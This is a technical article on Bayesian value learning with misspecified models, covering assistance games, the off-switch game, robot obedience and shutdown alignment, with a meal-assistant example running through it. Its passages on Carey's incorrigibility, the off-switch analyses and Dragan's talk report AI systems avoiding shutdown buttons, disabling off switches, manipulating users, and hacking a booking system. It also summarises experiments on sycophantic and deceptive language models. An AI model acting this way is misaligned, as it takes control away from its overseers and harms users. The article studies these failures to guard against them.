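Another of their theorems applies directly to the assistant's mistake. If a learner believes that its actions do not affect the results, it has a positive probability of settling at any given uniformly strict equilibrium, from any prior that gives positive weight to every hypothesis. So the designer can make the snack equilibrium unlikely by choosing a good prior, but cannot rule it out. Fudenberg and colleagues' example is a company that doesn't realise its output affects how much its competitor produces. High output would be best, because the competitor would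 usually respond by producing less. But if the company produces little, it sees the competitor produce a lot and concludes that there is no room to expand.

Without that belief, the learner may be unable to reach some equilibria. In another of their examples, a central bank would do best to fix its exchange rate. If it starts out wrongly confident that fixing the rate would probably lead to a speculative attack, it lets the currency float forever, much as the meal assistant never offered the new service.

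### When the learner never settles

If the user's reactions to the defaults are reversed, the assistant can never settle on a default. The user still values healthy meals but dislikes being steered, so they pick the healthy meal 30% of the time when it is the default and 80% of the time when the snack is. The healthy default now produces evidence for v = −1, which leads the assistant to switch to the snack default. That default produces evidence for v = +1, which leads it to switch back, so neither default is an equilibrium.

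The log-odds fall by an average of 0.4 a day under the healthy default and rise by an average of 0.6 a day under the snack default. These movements have to balance in the long run, so the assistant uses the healthy default on 60% of days (0.6 × 0.4 = 0.4 × 0.6). This mixture is the only Berk-Nash equilibrium. Under it, the user eats healthy meals half the time, so the two hypotheses fit equally well, and at even odds the assistant is indifferent between the defaults.

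The original user's reactions also allow a mixed equilibrium, in which the assistant uses the healthy default on 40% of days, but the assistant won't stay there. A few extra days of the healthy default produce more evidence for healthy meals, which leads to still more of them. With the contrary user, extra days of the healthy default produce evidence against it, which pushes the assistant back toward equilibrium.

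In the long run, this assistant is at least 95% sure of one value or the other on only about 7% of days. The user also rejects its default 74% of the time, which is plenty of evidence that something is wrong. Endless switching may therefore be easier to notice than the snack equilibrium, in which the user accepts the default on most days.

Fudenberg and colleagues credit Nyarko with pointing out in 1991 that a wrong model can cause such cycles when the agent's actions influence its data. Esponda and Pouzo give an example in which a monopolist can charge 2 or 10. Average sales are really 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one, but the monopolist's hypotheses don't let sales fall that steeply. After charging 2 for a while, it expects to sell 10 units at a price of 10, which would bring in more revenue. After charging 10 for a while, it expects more revenue at 2. In the only equilibrium,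 it charges 2 in 35 of every 36 sales periods and 10 in the other. Although it keeps trying both prices, it still expects to earn about 67 at each, when it really earns an average of 68 at the low price and 20 at the high one.

### Small errors among interacting learners

When several learners influence the same results, a tiny error can have a large effect. *Higher-Order Misspecification and Equilibrium Stability* (Murooka and Yamamoto, 2023) studies two producers who damage a shared environment. Its quality is a baseline minus θ times total production, plus random noise. The true value of θ is 0.8, but the producers know only that it is between 0.7 and 0.9. They see the quality but not each other's production. One of them is slightly too optimistic about the baseline.

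If both know about this difference of opinion, they learn θ almost correctly when the optimism is small. But suppose each assumes that the other shares their view of the baseline. Both still learn the truth if there is no optimism, but Murooka and Yamamoto prove that for any small enough positive amount, their beliefs almost surely end up at opposite extremes, with one certain that θ is 0.7 and the other that it is 0.9.

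The cause is that each producer misjudges what the other is doing. In this model, a producer who believes in a given θ produces 1 − θ. Ignore the small error about the baseline, and suppose that chance has led one of them to believe in 0.81 and the other in 0.79:

1. The first produces 0.19, assumes that the other does the same, and expects a total of 0.38. The second produces 0.21 and expects a total of 0.42.
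2. Total production is really 0.40, and it causes damage of 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.32.
3. The first producer attributes this damage to a total of 0.38, which suggests a θ of 0.32/0.38 = 0.84. The second attributes it to a total of 0.42, which suggests a θ of 0.76.

The evidence therefore points to values four times as far apart as the producers' current beliefs, and the gap between their beliefs grows. Without the initial error, the producers would start with the same beliefs and update them in the same way, so no gap would open.

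Learning does not always break down like this. For two similar producers with small errors, Murooka and Yamamoto's condition for breakdown is that θ and a belief in θ affect the result in opposite directions, and that the effect of one producer's belief is more than half as strong as the direct effect of θ. The example here meets this condition. A higher θ means more damage, but a producer who believes in a higher θ produces less and so reduces the damage, and this effect is twice as strong as the direct one. In a variant about teamwork, difficult conditions and a worker's belief that conditions are difficult both reduce output, so the workers' beliefs converge to the truth if they agree about the team's ability.

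Murooka and Yamamoto also discuss earlier work by Frick, Iijima and Ishii on people who learn mostly by watching one another. There too, a tiny mistake about how others interpret information can lead everyone to a belief far from the truth, but not if people keep getting their own evidence about the world. The two producers get new evidence every period and still go wrong, so a steady supply of data is not enough to prevent this.

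A household with several assistants could have the same structure if each assumed that the others shared its model of the user. A designer would then have to check how the assistants' beliefs affect one another's evidence, because testing each assistant alone could miss the problem.

### Language models and "Epistemic Traps"

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to language models. It uses Berk-Nash rationalizability, a wider concept that Esponda and Pouzo introduced in 2025, which covers every action that can persist, including actions that recur as part of a cycle. The paper argues that sycophancy, confident falsehoods and deception can be rational responses to a wrong model of the world, rather than temporary faults in training.

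In their model of sycophancy, a user states a false belief, and the agent either agrees or corrects the user. Agreeing earns a reward with probability S and correcting earns one with probability H. The agent wrongly assumes that these two probabilities add up to 1. If agreeing often pays, it infers that correcting seldom does. If the agent agrees on a share π of occasions, its best estimate of how often agreeing pays is

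π × S + (1 − π) × (1 − H)

It agrees when this estimate is above one half. An agent with a correct model would simply choose whichever action pays more often, but this agent's behaviour depends on whether each probability is above or below one half:

| | Correcting pays more than half the time | Correcting pays less than half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing pays less than half the time | Always corrects | Switches back and forth |
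| Agreeing pays more than half the time | May settle on either action | Always agrees |

For example, suppose agreeing is rewarded 60% of the time and correcting 90%. An agent that always agrees infers that correcting would be rewarded only 40% of the time, so it never tries correcting. If agreeing is instead rewarded 10% of the time and correcting 40%, taking either action makes the other look better, so the agent keeps switching.

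Xu and colleagues tested these predictions on six models released in 2024 and 2025: Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 nano. They told each model to maximise a "User Satisfaction Score" and gave it questions such as whether the earth is flat, from a user who thought it was. The model could agree with the user or correct them, and then saw its score. Each run lasted 50 rounds, and the prompt contained only the ten most recent. The researchers did ten runs for each of 100 combinations of reward probabilities.

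The results broadly matched the table. When only correcting the user was rewarded more than half the time, the models almost never agreed with the user near the end of the runs. When only agreeing was rewarded more than half the time, they almost always agreed. When both were rewarded more than half the time, different runs ended in different behaviour. The models switched most often when both were rewarded less than half the time.

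But a learner with a correct model and a short memory would behave similarly, so these results do not require the proposed explanation. Suppose the learner treats the two actions as unrelated, initially expects each to succeed half the time, always picks the one that looks better, and remembers only the last ten rounds. If both actions usually succeed, it stays with whichever works first and never finds out if the other is better. If both usually fail, it gives up on one, finds that the other fails too, and returns to the first once it has forgotten the early failures. If only one action succeeds more than half the time, it settles on that one.

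Xu and colleagues compare their theory only with a benchmark agent that already knows the reward probabilities, so they don't rule out this simpler account. A more direct test would be to show a model the results of agreeing and ask it to estimate how often correcting would be rewarded. If it had the wrong model that Xu and colleagues propose, its estimate for correcting would fall as agreeing was rewarded more often. Giving the models a longer history would also help, because the forgetful learner should switch less as its memory grows, and eventually choose the better action when both usually fail.

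The second experiment was about deception. A model could report a security weakness for a certain reward of 10, or exploit it and gain 100 if undetected but lose 100 if the security system caught it. Exploiting is the better choice if the risk of being caught is below 45%. The researchers varied the real risk from 0 to 100% and gave the models one of three system prompts. One described an optimist who put the risk below 10%, and another described a pessimist who put it above 90%. The third told the model to estimate the risk from its experience but to keep the estimate between 10% and 60%.

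The optimists exploited the weakness almost every time, even when the system always caught them. The pessimists almost never did, even when there was no risk. Models with the third prompt exploited it less often as the risk rose, but many still did so sometimes at risks above 45%.

This is weak evidence about how language models form beliefs, because the prompts dictated the beliefs. The optimist's prompt even included the line "you rarely update this belief, even after failures". The pessimist's prompt also made safety the highest priority. Models that simply follow instructions would reproduce the reported results for both the optimist and the pessimist, whether or not they normally learn the way the theory describes.

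Xu and colleagues conclude that developers should design agents that cannot form beliefs optimistic enough to justify unsafe actions. In their model, this design works whatever the real risk is, but it depends on the size of the rewards. If the reward for a successful exploit were more than 1,000 instead of 100, even an agent that put the risk at 90% would exploit the weakness.

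## Test the published guarantees for assistance

Most published guarantees for value learners concern assistance games, and most of those are claims that a certain policy is optimal within a model, meaning that it has the highest expected payoff if the prior and the behaviour model are right. For example, once the meal assistant is wrongly certain that the tempted user prefers snacks, filling the kitchen with them is optimal within its model. A convergence guarantee would have to show that the learner's beliefs or actions approach the right ones for a real person.

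### The original assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined assistance games in 2016 and proved that each game is equivalent to a planning problem for a single agent that cannot see the reward parameter. So in some optimal pair of strategies, the robot's actions depend only on the current situation and the probabilities it assigns to possible rewards. This makes the game much easier to solve than most games in which cooperating players have private information.

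The optimal pair is the best pair of strategies the two players could agree on before the person learns the reward. In one of the paper's examples, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, and only the person knows θ. If θ is 0.49, the person's best immediate choice is two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers a preference for staples and makes 90, for a total of 46.92. If the person instead makes one of each, they give up 0.02, but the robot then makes 50 of each, and the total is 51. In the optimal pair, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

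A user who has never heard of this arrangement will make two staples. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that programming both players to follow a coordinated plan is "clearly infeasible in reality", and they don't resolve how two independent players would arrive at compatible strategies. So the guarantee can fail the check on the behaviour model.

None of the paper's theorems is about convergence, although it ends with the hope of machines that "provably converge to the right purpose as they go along". *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) later presented a much faster exact solution method that also works for people who are not perfectly rational, but the designer still has to supply the model of how those people behave.

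### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked in *The Off-Switch Game* when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot has an action in mind but does not know what the action is worth to the person. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. Switching the robot off is worth 0 to the person.

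If the person always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse for the robot than acting or switching itself off. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be good or bad, because the person will allow it if it is good and block it if it is bad. The same argument shows why free information never lowers a decision-maker's expected payoff.

This result depends very little on what the robot believes about values. A robot that is wrongly 99.9% sure its action is good will still wait, as long as it thinks the person never errs. But few designers would build a robot to think that, and the behaviour models that let a robot learn from noisy choices assume that people do err. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

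Suppose, then, that the action is worth +1 with believed probability p and −1 otherwise, and that the robot thinks the person misjudges with probability e. The expected payoffs are:

- Acting: p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1
- Deferring: p(1 − e) − (1 − p)e = p − e
- Switching itself off: 0

Deferring is at least as good as acting until p exceeds 1 − e. In log-odds, this limit is ln((1 − e)/e), which is how much one veto from the person would lower the robot's log-odds. The robot therefore defers as long as a veto would change its decision. Deference ends once the log-odds pass 2.2 if e is 0.1, or 4.6 if e is 0.01.

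Suppose the action is filling the kitchen with snacks, and p is the meal assistant's probability that the user prefers them. The user answers the assistant's questions correctly 90% of the time, and the assistant knows this. For the tempted user, the log-odds in favour of snacks rise by an average of 0.2 per choice, so the average passes 2.2 after 11 choices. The log-odds move in whole steps, so an individual assistant stops asking when they first reach 3, which takes 15 choices on average.

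At that point the assistant is 95.3% sure that the user prefers snacks, so it expects 0.905 from acting and 0.853 from deferring. Acting is actually worth −1, and deferring is worth −0.1 because the user would veto the snacks nine times out of ten. By acting, the assistant does 0.9 worse than if it had deferred, although it expected to do 0.05 better. The chance of ever becoming this sure of the wrong value is 100% with the tempted user, but would be e^−3, or 5%, if the behaviour model were correct.

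The assistant might also apply its own behaviour model to the user's answers. It would then expect them to be wrong 26.9% of the time, and would stop deferring at a lead of just two snacks.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a more general version for a robot whose beliefs about the action's worth follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

advantage of deferring = σ² × (average slope) − |μ| × P(correction)

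The slope measures how much more likely the person is to allow the action for each extra unit of worth. A correction is a decision that overrides the robot's best guess. As the robot learns from other evidence, σ² shrinks towards zero, but the second term does not shrink to zero as long as the person sometimes errs and μ is not zero, so the robot eventually stops deferring. If the robot's beliefs and its estimate of the person's errors are right, it does better on average by no longer deferring.

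A designer could keep the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants, but this would make it less useful. In the paper's simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched that of a correct Bayesian, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

The calculation also assumes that the robot has no other source of information about the person's values. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with another source may have a reason to disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. They left this case, repeated play and wrong models to future work.

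Later analyses depend on beliefs in the same way. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), both players know the distribution from which the action's value is drawn. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot facing a person of limited rationality keeps its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain, and acknowledges that real players are unlikely to share a known prior.

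### What disobedience gains and loses

The off-switch game lasts one round. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a repeated version in which a person orders an action each round and the robot decides whether to obey. It compares a robot that always obeys with one that infers the person's reward function from the orders and does what seems best.

"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that a robot acting on its average estimate of the reward does at least as well in expectation, in every round, as a robot that always obeys. The two behave identically only if the person is perfectly rational. As the first robot's estimate converges to the true reward, it obeys only optimal orders. The proof of convergence assumes that the prior gives weight to the true reward and that the robot has the correct model of how likely the person is to give each order.

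Suppose the user orders each meal and the assistant can overrule the order. A user who orders the better meal 73.1% of the time will get it every time from an assistant that has learned the user's true values, a gain of 26.9 percentage points. The tempted user orders the better meal 40% of the time but never gets it, because the assistant has wrongly become certain that the user values snacks more and serves them at every meal. This assistant still obeys the 60% of orders that are for snacks, but it overrules all the orders that match the user's values.

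Milli and colleagues expected robots to have imperfect models and studied several errors, including a wrong assumption about how reliably the person picks the best option. This error does not affect a robot that adopts the single reward function under which the person's orders are most probable, but it changes the behaviour of a robot that averages over its posterior. The single-estimate robot also obeys a noisily rational person's first order if some reward function would make that order optimal and the designer limits the size of the rewards the robot considers.

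Leaving out a feature the person cares about is more dangerous than including an irrelevant one. Suppose an assistant assumes that the user's preferences are a linear function of portion size alone, so either the largest or the smallest portion must be best. A user who orders a medium portion to get the right amount of food will never receive it, because no preference the assistant considers makes medium the best choice. Milli and colleagues found that missing features make a robot too disobedient and can make it perform worse than one that always obeys. Irrelevant features make the robot more obedient, but it still performs better than one that always obeys. They recommend erring toward a model with more features.

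That advice does not save the tempted user, because the assistant already has the right feature and the right value on its list.

### Errors in the reward formula

All these robots have the right formula for the reward and are uncertain only about a parameter in it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens if the formula contains a mistake.

In Carey's scenarios, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50, and only the person knows which. In 10% of cases, a programmer's sign error makes the robot calculate the risky action's worth as 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54, so it takes the risky action whatever the person orders. The result is −50 in 5% of all cases, which lowers the average value by 2.5. Even if every other case yielded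 the maximum of 2, the average would be −0.6.

The person's orders cannot correct the robot. Under the faulty formula, the risky action is best for both values of θ, so an order to take the safe action is equally improbable under both. The robot treats the order as one of the rare mistakes that its model of the person's behaviour allows for, and learns nothing about θ. It treats an order to shut down the same way.

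Carey then gave the person a shutdown button and tried several changes to the robot.

| Change to the robot | What the faulty robot does | Best average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None, so it decides whether to obey the button | Ignores the order | Negative |
| Hard-wired to obey the button | Shuts down | 0.9 |
| Hard-wired, but it can take a route that avoids the button | Avoids the button | Negative |
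| The same, with a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, as do robots without the fault | 0 |
| The same, with compensation for what shutdown makes it lose, and a small cost for the detour | Shuts down | Positive |
| The same compensation, but a small gain from the detour | Avoids the button | Negative |

The off-switch theorem and the results on obedience still hold, because they require a correct posterior and the faulty robot cannot have one. No value of θ in its formula gives the person's real rewards, so value realizability fails. Carey objects that the theorems exclude the case where people most need a shutdown button, which is when something else in the system has gone wrong.

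The robot in this example would have obeyed if it had also been slightly unsure of its formula. Suppose it gives the correct formula a probability of 1% and assumes that the person picks at random 1% of the time. A single order to take the safe action then raises the probability that the risky one is worth −50 from 0.5% to about 50%, and the robot obeys. But this works because the designer anticipated the sign error. Carey argues that a designer would have to make the robot uncertain about everything that could matter, and that reasoning over all such possibilities is intractable.

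Checking a robot's predictions does not catch every error. Milli and colleagues proposed that a robot obey for a trial period, and then make its own decisions only if it predicted the person's orders well. Carey imagines a robot that represents two different actions as one. It predicts every order correctly, but after the trial period it always carries out the worse of the two actions.

### Learning the reward and acting on it together

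Rohin Shah and co-authors made a different argument for assistance games in 2020, comparing them with systems that learn a reward function in one part and maximise it in another. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues credit Shah and his co-authors with showing that an assistant can satisfy people's preferences better than traditional reward learning can.

One advantage is that an assistant has no incentive to distort its own evidence. Suppose satisfying a user who prefers snacks scores 1, satisfying one who prefers healthy meals scores 0.6 because healthy meals take more work, and serving the wrong food scores 0. Both preferences are equally likely. A two-part system, by contrast, has an estimator that counts every snack the user picks as evidence of a preference for snacks, and a planner that maximises the score under the estimator's final estimate. Anyone will pick snacks if the kitchen contains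 nothing else, so the planner can stock only snacks and make the estimator nearly certain that the user prefers them. That plan scores close to 1, while letting the user choose freely and then serving the right food would score an average of only 0.8.

A single Bayesian agent that knows the same facts gains nothing from this trick. It predicts the snacks equally under both values, so they leave its probability at one half, and it expects only 0.5 from serving them. It cannot plan to push its probabilities in a direction it likes, because they form a martingale under its own model.

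Critics object that an agent with a wrong model could do the same harm without any trick. An AI might predict that someone given heroin will ask for more. If its behaviour model treats such requests as a sign of what the person values, it will conclude that supplying heroin would help. Defenders reply that this agent has made an honest mistake about the reward. In an assistance game the reward stays fixed, so supplying heroin cannot make someone value it who did not value it before.

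The reply rules out only one cause of the harm. The assistant that set the default meal never tried to influence its own beliefs, yet it still became certain of the wrong value in 16% of runs. If a person's tastes change in response to what the assistant provides, the model's assumption of a fixed reward is also wrong.

### Conditions for shutting down when it matters

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, worked out when an assistance-game agent is "shutdown aligned". An agent has this property if it shuts down whenever that would be better for the person, judged by the information the person has. They prove that four conditions are sufficient:

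1. The agent's observations tell it the person's values with certainty.
2. Its decision determines whether it really shuts down.
3. The person never asks for shutdown when carrying on would be better.
4. The agent knows everything that the person observed before deciding, apart from the person's values, which condition 1 covers.

This result assumes Condition 1, which is what a convergence proof for a value learner is supposed to establish. The result is therefore not evidence that the learning will work. Condition 1 can fail for any reason the learning can fail, including evidence that cannot distinguish one set of values from another.

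A shutdown-aligned agent is also not guaranteed to obey the user. In Carey and Everitt's example, a chatbot manipulates a user's request, works out from it what the user really wants, and then does the opposite of what the user asked. This produces the right outcome if the user cares only about whether the conversation continues. If the user wants the chatbot to do as it is told, the same policy has a value of −1, whereas shutting down would have a value of 0.

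Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown-aligned agent obeys the shutdown requests it receives if its decision determines whether it shuts down, it does not always shut down, shutting down would do no harm on average, and it is uncertain enough to think shutdown might be best whenever the person requests it. An agent that is certain of the person's values, as condition 1 requires, lacks this uncertainty about a request it considers mistaken. The two results can both apply only if the person never makes a needless request.

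A wrong behaviour model can make an agent of this kind harmful. In another of their examples, a person wants one of three options and reports the choice accurately unless the agent manipulates them. The agent believes that manipulation would shift the report by one place in a known direction, so it manipulates the person and then reverses the shift. If the agent is right, its payoff is higher than the 2/3 it would get by obeying the person without manipulating them. If manipulation has a different effect, the agent picks a wrong option every time and gets −2/3, which is worse than the 0 it would get by shutting down.

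### Regret bounds without a behaviour model

The newest guarantees come from Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, who in 2026 gave the first efficient learning algorithms with proofs for repeated assistance games. Their assistant needs neither a prior over values nor a model of how the person chooses.

The published guarantees bound regret, the gap between the reward the person and the assistant collect and a benchmark. The benchmark is a share of 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reward from the best fixed pair of rules chosen in hindsight. One rule sets what the person does given each preference, and the other sets how the assistant responds to each of the person's actions. Over T rounds, regret grows no faster than T^(3/4), ignoring logarithms. Regret per round therefore goes to zero, but halving the bound on it takes 16 times as many rounds. If the two players agree beforehand on a code in which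 sequences of the person's actions spell out new rules for the assistant, regret grows like √T, and halving the per-round bound takes four times as many rounds.

The proof has three steps:

1. Imagine a central planner that picks both rules. Each extra option the assistant's rule provides adds less value than the one before it. Efficient algorithms for problems with this structure can guarantee 63% of the best possible value.
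2. The person runs the planner's algorithm on their own past preferences and plays the person's half of its plan.
3. The algorithm seldom changes the plan. The assistant learns by trial which response to each action pays best, so it has time to catch up after each change. The total regret is at most the planner's regret plus the cost of catching up.

Step 2 replaces the behaviour model used in the other guarantees. The assistant no longer has to assume how people behave, but the theorem requires the user to run an optimisation algorithm over their whole history of preferences. If the user does something else, only the part of the result about the assistant still holds. The assistant will respond to the user's actions almost as well as the best rule that changes only occasionally, provided that the user's behaviour does not react to what the assistant did earlier. If those actions carry little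 information about what the user wants, even the best response will be poor.

The assistant also sees the true reward after every round, so it would learn that healthy meals are better for the user even if temptation affects what the user picks. A real assistant sees only signals such as whether the user took the meal or left a good rating, and treating such a signal as the reward brings back an assumption about behaviour. If the assistant counts a meal as a success whenever the tempted user picks it, snacks succeed 60% of the time and healthy meals 40%. It will learn to stock snacks and have almost no regret by its own measure.

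The guarantee of 63% of the best possible reward is modest too. If a user wants a healthy meal on 70% of days and a snack on the rest, an assistant that ignores the user and always serves healthy meals gets 70%. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 63% in every game unless RP and NP, two classes of computational problem that most computer scientists believe to be different, are the same. In a small game, though, a designer could search through all the pairs of rules.

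Even in a game with two actions for each player, the T^(3/4) bound guarantees nothing until about 25 million rounds have passed, assuming the constant omitted from the formula is 1. Before then, the bound exceeds the number of rounds. Actual performance can be far better than a worst-case bound, and the paper acknowledges that the bound's dependence on the number of actions may be loose.

Finally, the proof applies only if the user's preferences do not depend on earlier rounds, so it does not cover an assistant that gives the user a taste for snacks by serving them. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove fundamental limits on what an assistant can learn in such cases.

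### Assistance in one round

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac keep the Bayesian learner but make the person's actions much more informative. In their block-building task, two blocks are already stacked. One goal needs two more blocks beside the stack, and the other needs one beside it and one on top. The person places a block, and then the robot finishes the structure.

Suppose the robot assumes that the person acts as if working alone. Someone who wants two side blocks always starts at the side, while someone who wants one of each starts there half the time. A side block therefore doubles the odds that the goal is two side blocks. If the robot began with a probability below 1/3 for that goal, it still considers the other one more likely and puts its block on top. If the person starts on top instead, the robot adds a side block. Someone who wants two side blocks cannot get them, because the structure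 is finished before the robot has enough evidence. This happens even though the person is perfectly rational, the prior includes the true goal, and the robot's model is correct for people who work alone.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot instead assumes that people choose their blocks to teach it. Choosing a side block then signals that the goal is two side blocks, choosing a top block signals that the goal is one of each, and the robot is certain of the goal after one move. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, in the limit where both players are perfectly rational, this approach gives an optimal pair of strategies in every game where each goal has its own signal and sending it has no downside for the person. The computation takes about as long as it would if the robot knew the goal.

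The result depends on users knowing that they are teaching. In the paper, a correct shape scores 2 and a wrong one scores 0. With users who teach, the new robot always scores 2. If users act as if they were alone and the two-sided goal has a probability of 0.2, the new robot misreads half of those who want one block of each kind and averages 1.2. The ordinary robot builds the more likely shape every time and averages 1.6.

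Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer such worries by pointing out that their robot gives people more control whether or not its model of them is accurate. That is true here, since a user who discovers the signals can get either shape, while the ordinary robot never builds two side blocks for anyone. Which robot is better depends on whether users will have the chance to learn the signals before a mistake does serious harm.

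This method cannot handle larger games. AssistanceZero, a 2025 algorithm by Cassidy Laidlaw and co-authors, performs well in experiments, as does the method by Malik and colleagues. According to Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, neither comes with a proof that a learner eventually plays such games optimally.

### How far language models resemble these learners

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe as a conventional way of aligning AI systems, usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model. It therefore depends on a behaviour model, as the meal assistant does.

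In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024), a co-author of the original assistance-game paper, notes that RLHF goes straight to a single estimate of the reward function. A language model trained on that estimate does not hold probabilities over what its user values or defer because a veto would be informative, so the off-switch theorem does not apply to it. A chatbot may still ask questions and accept correction, but developers have to test whether it does.

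Dragan argues that keeping a full distribution over reward functions would help with accidental correlations. If people like answers with a few emojis, a single estimate may imply that more emojis are always better, while a distribution would leave that open. A distribution would not help with systematically wrong feedback. In one of Dragan's examples, a user asks for a table at a full restaurant. The AI hacks the booking system and replaces someone else's reservation, and the user, who sees only the booking, approves. With each such approval, a Bayesian learner that assumed the user had seen everything would become more confident that hacking is acceptable.

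Language models add a complication that the meal assistant lacks. Dragan expects capable models to know quite well what people would object to, without training having made that knowledge their goal. Asking a model what people want has not yet given developers a reliable goal either. In Dragan's example, a model was asked about a plan to make people falsely believe they were happy. It rejected the plan when asked to explain its answer, but accepted it when asked only for yes or no.

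### The guarantees and the checks

| Guarantee | Main assumptions | Check it can fail | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, assistance game: in some optimal pair, the robot acts only on the current situation and its beliefs | Shared prior; both players follow the agreed strategies | Behaviour model | Optimal planning for a known prior and known behaviour |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, off-switch game: the robot defers | The robot thinks the person never errs, or is uncertain enough to let a veto change its mind | Behaviour model | Deference for as long as the robot trusts a veto more than its own judgement |
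| Milli and colleagues: acting on inferred values is at least as good as obeying | Correct posterior | Behaviour model; value realizability, as in the scenarios by Carey | An advantage over obedience when the model is right or has irrelevant extra features |
| Assistance instead of separate reward learning: no incentive to distort evidence | One coherent Bayesian agent; fixed values | Behaviour model; effect of the learner's own actions | No deliberate distortion, though honest errors remain |
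| Carey and Everitt: the agent shuts down when it should | It already knows the person's values; the person makes no needless requests | Identification and every other check on learning | Correct shutdown once learning has succeeded |
| Ananthakrishnan and colleagues: regret per round goes to zero against 63% of the best joint reward | Visible rewards; a person who follows the algorithm; preferences that do not react to the assistant | Behaviour model, if the reward is only feedback; effect of the learner's own actions | Near-best responses to the person's actions, if the rewards are real and the person does not react to the assistant |
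| Lazarski and Fernández Fisac: the robot learns the goal in one move | Perfectly rational players; a free and distinct signal for each goal | Behaviour model, if the person is not teaching | Control for users who know the signals |

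## Detect and repair the failures

Bayes' rule only compares a learner's hypotheses with one another, so the learner can become certain of a hypothesis that predicts badly. To notice this, someone has to compare its predictions directly with the data.

### Tests of fit

The tempted user values healthy meals but picks them only 40% of the time. The assistant becomes certain that v = −1, which predicts about 27 healthy meals in 100 choices, with a standard deviation of 4.4. The user picks about 40, which is 3 standard deviations more than predicted. If the hypothesis were true, a count that high would occur only about 0.3% of the time, so a designer who ran this test would have good reason to reject the model.

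The test works less well in other cases. The table gives the typical result for 100 choices.

| Case | Healthy meals predicted | Healthy meals picked | Gap in standard deviations | Inferred preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempted user, v is +1 or −1 | 27 | 40 | 3.0 | Wrong |
| Tempted user, v can be any number | 40 | 40 | 0 | Wrong |
| Snack default, v is +1 or −1 | 27 | 30 | 0.7 | Wrong |
| Snack default, v can be any number | 30 | 30 | 0 | Wrong |
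| Healthy default, v is +1 or −1 | 73 | 80 | 1.6 | Right |
| Mildly tempted user, v is +1 or −1 | 73 | 60 | 3.0 | Right |

Allowing more values hides the error without correcting it. In the snack equilibrium, even the assistant with only two values fits so well that the gap would take about 810 days to reach 2 standard deviations. With the mildly tempted user, the assistant fails the test even though it has the right value. The quality of the fit therefore does not establish whether the inferred values are right.

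A test is more useful on data from circumstances that the learner usually avoids. Suppose the assistant in the snack equilibrium allows any v and has settled on −0.847. It expects a healthy meal on 30% of days, whatever the default. If the designer switches to the healthy default for ten days, the user will typically pick eight healthy meals. The assistant's model gives eight or more a probability of 0.16%. Using Bayes' rule, the assistant would treat those ten days as slightly more evidence for healthy meals, but the test shows that defaults matter.

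An assistant that checks for a gap of 2 standard deviations after every choice will eventually raise an alarm even if its model is right. A safer rule is to raise the alarm only when a rival forecast has given the observed choices at least 100 times as much probability as any hypothesis in the prior has. If one of the hypotheses is true, the chance that this ever happens is at most 1%, by Ville's bound. For the tempted user, a rival that always predicts 40% would need about 114 choices to trigger the alarm. However, the designer has to think of a suitable rival or build one that learns.

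An alarm also doesn't show what to change. The tempted user's choices perfectly fit both the temptation hypothesis and the taste hypothesis, under which the user mildly prefers snacks, so the designer can't tell from the test which one to add.

Standard modelling assumptions can fail such tests too. In deep Q-learning, a neural network estimates the long-run reward of each action. Bayesian versions usually assume that the mismatches between successive estimates follow a normal distribution. *Priors Matter* (van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan, 2025) tested this assumption on agents trained in 19 environments and concluded that neither the normal distribution nor the logistic distribution, a common alternative, was correct.

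A learner could also adjust its caution to how well its models fit the data. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, analyses an agent that hedges against the possibility that the true model is missing from its list. The agent hedges less when its models explain past observations well, which can make its behaviour cycle. This would help with the tempted user if the assistant considered only two values of v. But an assistant that allowed any v would fit the data perfectly, so it would stop hedging while it was still wrong.

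### Adding the missing cause

The most direct repair is to put the missing cause into the behaviour model. Suppose the designer discovers that defaults matter and gives the assistant these two hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Healthy meals under the healthy default | Healthy meals under the snack default |
|---|---|---|
| Values healthy meals (v = +1) | 80% | 30% |
| Values snacks (v = −1) | 70% | 20% |

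The first is exactly right for the user, so joint realizability holds. The hypotheses also differ under both defaults, so the assistant can't get stuck by choosing one of them. Under the snack default, each choice moves the log-odds towards the truth by an average of

0.3 ln(0.3/0.2) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.8) = 0.028

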